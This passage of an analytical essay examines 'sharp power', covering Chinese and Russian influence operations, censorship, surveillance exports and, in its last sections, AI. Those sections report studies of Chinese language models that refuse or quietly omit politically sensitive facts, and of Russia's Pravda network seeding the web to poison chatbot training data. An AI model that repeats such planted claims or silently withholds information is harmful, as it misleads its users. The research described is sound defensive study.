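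This effect is very large, but it does not mean that Chinese television is transforming world opinion, because the researchers chose what people watched and then asked for their views. Many participants also knew little about China, and 43 percent of the nature-film group thought it had a democratic political system. Mazzocco notes that outside the experiment, negative views of China had been growing, especially in rich democracies. One likely reason is that few people watch Chinese state media. Incerti and his co-authors cite another experiment, in which CGTN most persuaded the people least likely to choose to watch it.

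For a more recent experiment, reported in *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some participants saw ordinary entertainment mixed with videos by pro-China influencers, others saw it mixed with Chinese state media, and a comparison group saw nothing about China. Four-fifths of participants could skip videos, as they could on the real app, while the rest had to watch whatever appeared.

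Each extra minute of influencer video made Americans more favourable to China by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale, while each extra minute of state media made them less favourable by about 0.05 points. Incerti and colleagues had predicted that both kinds of video would help China, so they were not looking for a backlash. The most persuasive videos showed modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure. The state videos that lowered favourability most criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power. Neither influencer nor state videos changed how many people clicked to sign a petition commemorating the Tiananmen massacre and condemning the Chinese government, and nobody knows how long the shifts in opinion last.

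The state media result supports Nye's view that much official publicity is wasted. The influencer result fits poorly with Walker and Ludwig's view that authoritarian influence was not principally about attraction, because videos of impressive trains and cities attract people in an ordinary way. It is also unclear how much of this content the Chinese government is responsible for. The researchers classified 204 accounts as "foreign influencers" because they posted often and favourably about China and were not known state media. Those criteria would include sincere enthusiasts as well as people Beijing had paid. By the researchers' estimate, a typical account could earn $400 to $800 a month from its videos, so its owner might not need financial help from Beijing.

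The European Union's ban on RT and Sputnik in March 2022 provided a natural experiment for studying Russian influence. In *Censorship in Democracy*, Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues (2024) analysed 775,616 English-language tweets about the war in Ukraine, scoring each by whether it resembled the language of Russian or Ukrainian government accounts. They compared users in five EU countries with users in Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which had not yet banned the outlets.

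Among users who had replied to or retweeted RT or Sputnik, the ban cut the average pro-Russian slant by 63.1 percent, but the slant returned to its earlier level within two weeks. Caesmann and colleagues found that the most active pro-Russian accounts did not cut back, and a few may have posted more. The two outlets had apparently supplied material that sympathetic users repeated, and other suppliers soon replaced them. Since the researchers measured tweets, not beliefs, RT may have changed what its followers posted without changing anyone's mind. Gregory Eady and colleagues found no discernible effect on attitudes or behaviour from exposure to Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 American election.

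Confucius Institutes seem to make local news about China slightly more favourable. In *Rising Powers and Grassroots Image Management*, Brazys and Dukalskis (2019) used a global database that scores the tone of news reports. They compared places near an open institute with places where one would open later, which helps to account for China choosing friendly locations. The tone of reporting on local events involving China was about 6 percent better near an open institute. Elsewhere, they called such gains "modest" and thought that China's conduct in the South China Sea or towards ethnic minorities might cancel them out.

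The tone of the news could improve because journalists liked China more, because cultural events gave them something pleasant to cover, or because people near the institute avoided awkward subjects. A tone score cannot distinguish these causes, though Nye would call the first two soft power and the third is the self-censorship that worries Walker.

### Why polls can miss successful censorship

Favourability polls are an even worse guide to censorship. Suppose a publisher drops a book critical of China before anyone hears of it. The censorship has worked, but readers have no reason to change their opinion of China, so its rating stays the same. If a journalist exposes the decision, the rating may fall, even if the book never appears. China can therefore have low ratings whether censorship is effective or absent.

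Walker and his co-authors wanted to count cases instead. After the Dalai Lama gave the 2017 commencement address at the University of California, San Diego, a Chinese government agency stopped accepting scholarship applications from students who wanted to go there. In August 2018 Saudi Arabia withdrew funding from 15,000 students in Canada after the Canadian foreign ministry criticised its treatment of human rights activists. Walker and his co-authors also list films whose scripts were changed by studios, including *Pixels*, which lost a scene of aliens damaging the Great Wall.

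Counting cases is better than polling for this purpose, but the total would still be hard to interpret. The count includes the San Diego case, even though the Dalai Lama gave his speech, but omits silent self-censorship. A rising number could mean more censorship or better reporting. Researchers would also need to know how many books, films and lectures went ahead despite pressure, and nobody keeps a list of those. The three authors acknowledge that governments may censor the reporting on which the data depend.

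The best evidence therefore supports a narrower claim. The Cambridge and Australian cases show that Beijing can get particular institutions to censor, at least until somebody objects. It is unknown how often Beijing succeeds without anyone noticing. "So effective" is too strong, for the Russian evidence in particular. Nye's point about poor returns applies to attempts to win admirers, which are only part of what the two governments do.

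### What the Forum proposed

The Forum had meanwhile moved from describing influence to recommending responses. Between February 2020 and April 2021 it published eight papers. The National Endowment for Democracy's *About the Sharp Power and Democratic Resilience Series* groups them under media, knowledge, technology and "corrosive capital", meaning money from autocracies that undermines democratic institutions. Martin Hála, for instance, examined a Chinese company's dealings with the Czech elite, and Ruslan Stefanov and Martin Vladimirov examined Russian investment in Argentina and Bolivia. The series stretched the concept well beyond the media and cultural activity of the 2017 study, since buying the loyalty of officials is hard power in Nye's terms.

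In the concluding paper, *A Full-Spectrum Response to Sharp Power*, Walker and Ludwig (2021) want police and regulators to deal with covert or coercive interference, and universities, publishers, media and technology companies to set their own standards and coordinate with one another. A company might commit in advance to refusing a foreign government's requests to alter a map or punish an employee. Coordination matters because a publisher that resists alone can lose the Chinese market to a rival that complies. But the rival still gains by abandoning the shared standards, and Walker and Ludwig offer little to prevent this beyond a warning that standards will spiral downwards.

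They thought Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic had "arguably made the most progress", but did not measure that progress. Walker was still pessimistic in October 2022. The Journal of Democracy's *Christopher Walker* page summarizes his article as saying that "a handful of democracies" had responded effectively and that most societies were dangerously underequipped.

Walker next edited a 2023 book, *Defending Democracy in an Age of Sharp Power*, with William Dobson and Tarek Masoud. In his essay for the book, *The Persistent Threat of Sharp Power to Democracy*, he concludes that transparency alone is not enough. Exposure had been central to the 2017 recommendations, but it does little when the officials who should act on it benefit from the foreign money. He proposes giving independent groups a say in decisions that autocrats prefer to settle privately with ministers, and setting up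 national "knowledge hubs" to share expertise on China and Russia. He also grants that Russian messages about the invasion of Ukraine had "largely fallen on deaf ears in the West", though he thinks they did better in much of the global South.

### How the term lost ground

When Justin Kempf introduced Walker on Democracy Paradox in April 2026, he said that sharp power had been a popular term almost ten years earlier but "has largely fallen out of favor in recent years". This surprised him because he thought the practice had become more common. He gave no figures, and some scholars still use the term. *China's Soft and Sharp Power in Europe*, for example, treats Confucius Institutes as channels for both soft and sharp power.

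This may be partly because governments had other terms that suited them better. Australian law refers to "foreign interference". American agencies use "foreign malign influence", which GAO defines as subversive, undeclared, coercive or criminal activity by foreign governments or others to affect another nation's attitudes or behaviour. That definition includes much of what "sharp power" describes, and it applies to any foreign government, democratic or not.

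Some researchers and officials still apply the term "soft power" to Confucius Institutes, although Walker and Ludwig wanted analysts to stop using it. Han and Cappelletti (2025) study the institutes under that term in *Perceptions of China's soft power*. In 2023, FBI officials told GAO that China might use the institutes as a "soft power tool", and that this could lead to open requests to censor topics or events.

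In March 2025 the Endowment sued the Trump administration for withholding money that Congress had appropriated to it. The dispute threatened funding for the Forum's research, but it came too late to explain why the FBI was still talking about soft power in 2023. Walker left the Endowment in 2025 and is now a vice president at the Center for European Policy Analysis.

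## How the idea was extended to surveillance technology and AI

The Endowment's 2017 report, "Sharp Power", discussed technology mainly because people read news on websites and social media. In his July 2018 essay, Walker added that sharp power "pierces the digital realm", but his examples were still about speech. Beijing had pressed Google and Facebook to remove selected content and was looking more closely at what Chinese citizens wrote on foreign apps. He predicted that the Chinese and Russian governments would probably use artificial intelligence (AI) to devise "ever more precise methods of censorship".

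By January 2020 Walker and colleagues thought that perhaps no domain was as "pivotal" to sharp power's effect on democracy as technology. Their first example was Wikipedia, where the BBC had found more than a thousand slanted edits to nearly two dozen articles on subjects sensitive in China. One edit changed the description of Taiwan from "a state in East Asia" to a Chinese province. The BBC could not prove who had made the edits. If Beijing organised them, they are a good example of sharp power, because the source was hidden and the aim was to change what readers could learn.

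Their other examples were further from the original idea. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had "safe-city" surveillance projects in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Russian companies were selling equipment modelled on SORM, which gives the Russian authorities copies of all internet traffic. The Chinese and Russian governments were also trying to shape international rules. Russia, for instance, promoted a definition of cybersecurity that included control over information inside a state's borders.

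Walker and his co-authors conceded that autocracies cannot simply reproduce their surveillance states abroad. The technology's effect depends on who uses it and on each country's legal safeguards, so they worried most about places with weak oversight. They understated this concession, because if the same cameras help suppress protests in one country and only direct traffic in another, the buyer's government explains most of the difference.

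### Hoffman on services and control

Samantha Hoffman, then an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, made the fullest case for including technology in the concept of sharp power. In *Double-Edged Sword* (2021), she calls the Chinese Communist Party's approach "tech-enhanced authoritarianism", meaning that technology strengthens the Party's existing methods of control and does not create fundamentally new ones.

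Hoffman argues that technology serves sharp power directly when a government uses it to censor, to watch people or to run an information campaign. It helps indirectly when a government uses data to learn about the audiences it wants to influence. Her main example of the indirect use is Global Tone Communications Technology, a translation and data company controlled by the Party's Central Propaganda Department. The company says it collects material in more than 65 languages, as much as two to three petabytes a year, or the equivalent of roughly 20 billion Facebook photos. With enough of this data, propagandists could learn what different foreign audiences believe and write for each of them, much as advertisers do. In 2021, though, this was more a plan than something the Party had done successfully. Hoffman admits that it is not clear what the Party will eventually do with the data, and she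 describes a Chinese influence campaign that Twitter removed in June 2020 as not highly sophisticated.

Her most useful point is that one system can provide both services and political control. The Party's concept of "social management" covers both cooperative and coercive ways of running society and draws no clear line between public safety and the Party's own security. A smart electricity meter gives a household accurate bills, but it may also help police notice unusual consumption that suggests an illegal gathering. A "city brain", which combines data from many departments, can clear traffic for an ambulance or for police on their way to a protest. Residents have little reason to object because the benefits are usually more immediate than any harm.

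Hoffman acknowledges that any government could misuse a smart meter, but she gives two reasons why it matters that the supplier is Chinese. First, Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, so a private company has no real power to withhold data. Second, Chinese technical standards can have political purposes built into them. For example, more than a dozen research institutes, companies and police bodies drafted a 2015 Chinese standard for facial recognition that includes fields for a person's ethnicity. She argues that if other countries adopt such standards, they also adopt some of the Party's priorities.

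The legal argument is strong for data that a Chinese company holds, but applies less to equipment whose data stays with the buyer. The argument about standards depends on which ones other countries adopt. Hoffman reports that the number of technical committee secretariats China held in the International Organization for Standardization rose by 73 percent between 2011 and 2020. This is evidence of growing participation, but not that a committee adopted a repressive rule.

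### The CloudWalk agreement

In 2018 Zimbabwe's government signed an agreement with CloudWalk, a Chinese facial-recognition company, to build a national face database and monitoring system. Under the agreement, Zimbabwe would send its citizens' biometric data to China, and CloudWalk would use it to recognise people of different ethnic groups more reliably. Facial recognition becomes more accurate when developers train it on more faces, and on more varied ones. The improved product would be easier to sell elsewhere, and later customers could supply more data in the same way.

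Hoffman says in an endnote that she does not know whether CloudWalk's agreement with the Zimbabwean government ever went ahead, so it is evidence only of what the two sides intended. Even if they carried it out, CloudWalk did not have to deceive the government, which was trading its citizens' facial data for a product. The citizens would have good reason to object, but the trade alone would not have censored or misled them. That would have required a further step, such as using the system to track down journalists.

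### The Endowment's later work

The Endowment continued to work on technology after Hoffman's paper, though not always under the name "sharp power". In April 2024 the Forum worked with Stanford University and a Hoover Institution project called China's Global Sharp Power to hold a workshop on the spread of digital authoritarianism, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Getting Ahead of Digital Repression*. In *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a report for the Forum the following February, Weber (2025) credits Hoffman's term but chooses one of his own. He covers AI surveillance, devices that read brain activity or bodily reactions, quantum computers that could break present-day encryption, and state digital currencies. He says Chinese AI surveillance products have reached more than eighty countries.

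Weber also explains that language models used for surveillance can pick out anger or dissatisfaction with the political system even when the writer avoids the banned words that older censorship software looked for. Walker had predicted this kind of precision in 2018.

Some analysts doubt that other governments can use these tools the way China does. In 2019 Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole argued that China's system was too expensive for most of them. Weber answers that even poor governments such as Zimbabwe's and Uganda's have found the money, and that Chinese sellers help with free trials, subsidised prices and state loans. Ecuador paid in oil. Other sceptics say that China's surveillance depends on its police and informers, which it cannot export. Weber replies that many autocracies already have large security forces. China had about one uniformed police officer for every 700 people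 a decade ago, whereas East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166.

Weber is convincing on cost, but less so on organisation. A large police force may still use data badly, and he acknowledges that some governments with vast surveillance systems use the results haphazardly against particular individuals. A summary of Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, describes even the Chinese system as corrupt, costly and heavily dependent on human effort. The Party wants AI to do most of that work. If it succeeds, the sceptics' argument about police and informers will weaken, because a buyer of the system will need fewer trained people.

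The Forum returned to the older term in July 2026 with a new report. *Testing the Limits* (Sheives, Cooley and colleagues, 2026) says that Chinese and Russian sharp power now reaches far more sectors than before. In the chapter on China, Caroline Costello and William Nee argue that Beijing supplies "an entire operating system for authoritarian governance", including equipment, software, legal models and trained staff. They report that China trained up to 20,000 foreign police officers between 2000 and 2025. They describe Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that installs equipment in state-owned data centres so that governments can block websites and monitor users. Documents leaked in September 2025 showed its system monitoring 81 million internet connections in Myanmar at once.

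The concept had become very broad by this point. Sheives and colleagues treat "sharp power" as another name for transnational authoritarian influence, and their examples include fuelling insurgencies and giving security assistance to autocrats. Supporting an insurgency is hard power on any definition, and calling it sharp power as well makes it harder to say what the term excludes.

### Whether an openly bought system is sharp power

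Hoffman repeats Walker and Ludwig's metaphor of piercing, but it seems hard to apply when a government itself requests, buys and operates a surveillance system. Weber cites research showing that China exports surveillance AI disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, and that these governments are more likely to import it during periods of unrest and increased repression. The researchers concluded that the buyers want to shore up their political control.

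These findings are good evidence of demand but weak evidence of Beijing's motives, because a company interested only in profit would also sell most to the governments that most wanted the product. Weber argues that the sales help Beijing because autocrats are more open than democrats to close security ties with China. He may well be right, but a government can benefit from a sale without having planned it as an influence operation.

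The buyer's citizens are in a different position from their government. Huawei employees helped officials in Uganda and Zambia get into the phones of political opponents. If sharp power means damage to free debate, these cases qualify, however willing the two governments were. That definition would also cover companies from democracies that sold similar help. A product's nationality is also hard to establish. In November 2024 Lenovo, a Hong Kong-based company whose largest shareholder is Chinese, announced that it would supply Barcelona and other cities with an AI system for searching video footage. The system relies on software from Nvidia, an American company.

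Technology fits the concept better when a government uses it against people in another country. Sheives and colleagues cite research by Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital spying, which found that Chinese operatives had put malware into Uyghur-language software to spy on Uyghur human rights groups. They also report that someone using a ChatGPT account linked to Chinese law enforcement had planned and documented smear campaigns against Beijing's critics. Both operations used deception against people Beijing wanted to silence. The second counts as sharp power even though it used an American product.

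Exported cameras might give Beijing the same reach. Weber notes that Thailand and some other buyers regularly hand Chinese dissidents back to China, and he expects police in these countries to use Chinese equipment to find the dissidents. His fear is reasonable, but he describes no case in which the equipment led to an arrest.

### What Chinese language models leave out

Language models are closer than surveillance technology to the original subject of sharp power, because people use them to learn about the world. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They chose subjects that Beijing was known to censor, such as protests and dissidents, and added some less sensitive ones for comparison. They asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations.

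When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely inaccurate about 8 percent of the time, which is within the American range.

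Chinese models might refuse more often because their developers train them on text from China's censored internet. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. Refusals fell, but the difference between languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed on the 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before August 2023, when new Chinese rules required AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Pan and Xu caution that this does not prove the rules caused the refusals, since ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its openness. The newest models they tested date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

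Refusals are a less worrying kind of censorship because they at least show the user that something is missing. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a 2025 audit of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals but many answers that left out critical material or replaced it with the government's framing. The audit also found that the model's written reasoning and final answer differed most on politically sensitive questions. Its refusal rate was lower than the 36 percent Pan and Xu reported, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on the questions and the version tested.

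This censorship can reach people who never knowingly use a Chinese product. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish their models' parameters, so developers anywhere can build on them. Sheives and colleagues report that Chinese models' share of weekly open-model use rose from 1.2 percent to 30 percent between 2024 and 2025. Developers can also "distil" a model by training another one on its answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it. Skilled developers can remove some of the censorship, but the China Media Project, a research group that monitors Chinese media, tested ten applications built on Chinese models and found that none had removed all of it.

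By Nye's disclosure test, a chatbot that openly refuses to discuss Tiananmen is less of a problem than an app that quietly repeats Beijing's account and doesn't name the model behind it. Whether Beijing is aiming at foreigners is less certain. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models with questions about political figures in six languages, and found refusals or omissions across the models, mostly suited to each company's domestic audience. Foreign users may therefore be getting censorship that Chinese companies designed for people at home. This might not count as sharp power if the term requires an intention to influence foreigners, but it does if the effects are enough.

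If the term is applied to Chinese models, it is fair to ask whether it also fits American ones. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and judged how favourable each description was. The results varied between regions, but American models also differed from one another on progressive values. A company's political slant can mislead users, but Pan and Xu count only censorship under a government order as censorship. That distinction seems right here, as long as it also applies to orders from the US government.

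Pan and Xu, Noels, and Buyl all describe their subject as censorship or ideology, and they study what models write rather than what users come to believe. They show that Chinese models withhold information from people who ask for it, but not how many foreigners ask such questions or whether those who do check the answers elsewhere.

### Russian websites written for chatbots

Russia's best-known effort targets AI models built in other countries. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites, now known as the Pravda network. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a new language model, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently aimed more at AI developers who collect text from the web than at human readers. Researchers call this "LLM grooming". The practice resembles that of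 the Polish websites that republished Russian stories without naming the source, except that chatbots now repeat the stories.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network and reported that the chatbots repeated them in 33 percent of answers. Lawfare cites the test in describing grooming as a deliberate attempt to corrupt AI systems.

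Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited Pravda sites. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

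All 34 citations appeared in responses to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. None came from the three prompts on widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations on all kinds of questions.

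That last step is doubtful, because a data void explains why a chatbot cites a Pravda site but not why someone put the article there. Flooding the web with articles works best where nobody else has written anything, so one would expect grooming to work first on obscure subjects. Riddle also considers the two sets of findings compatible, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose.

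Alyukov and his colleagues are more convincing about the size of the effect. Few people ask about Armenian laboratories, and those who do will usually get a warning or a correction. Their test was small, used only English and took place on one day in April 2025, but a later check had a similar result. A writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) retried some of NewsGuard's prompts that November and found no Pravda links, though the writer calls the test anecdotal.

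These chatbots could also search the web, so the audit cannot show whether a given false claim came from training data or a live search. The source affects the defence, because a search company can demote a site as soon as someone identifies it, whereas a developer has to exclude it before training begins. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM* excluded the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from their Russian-language training data.
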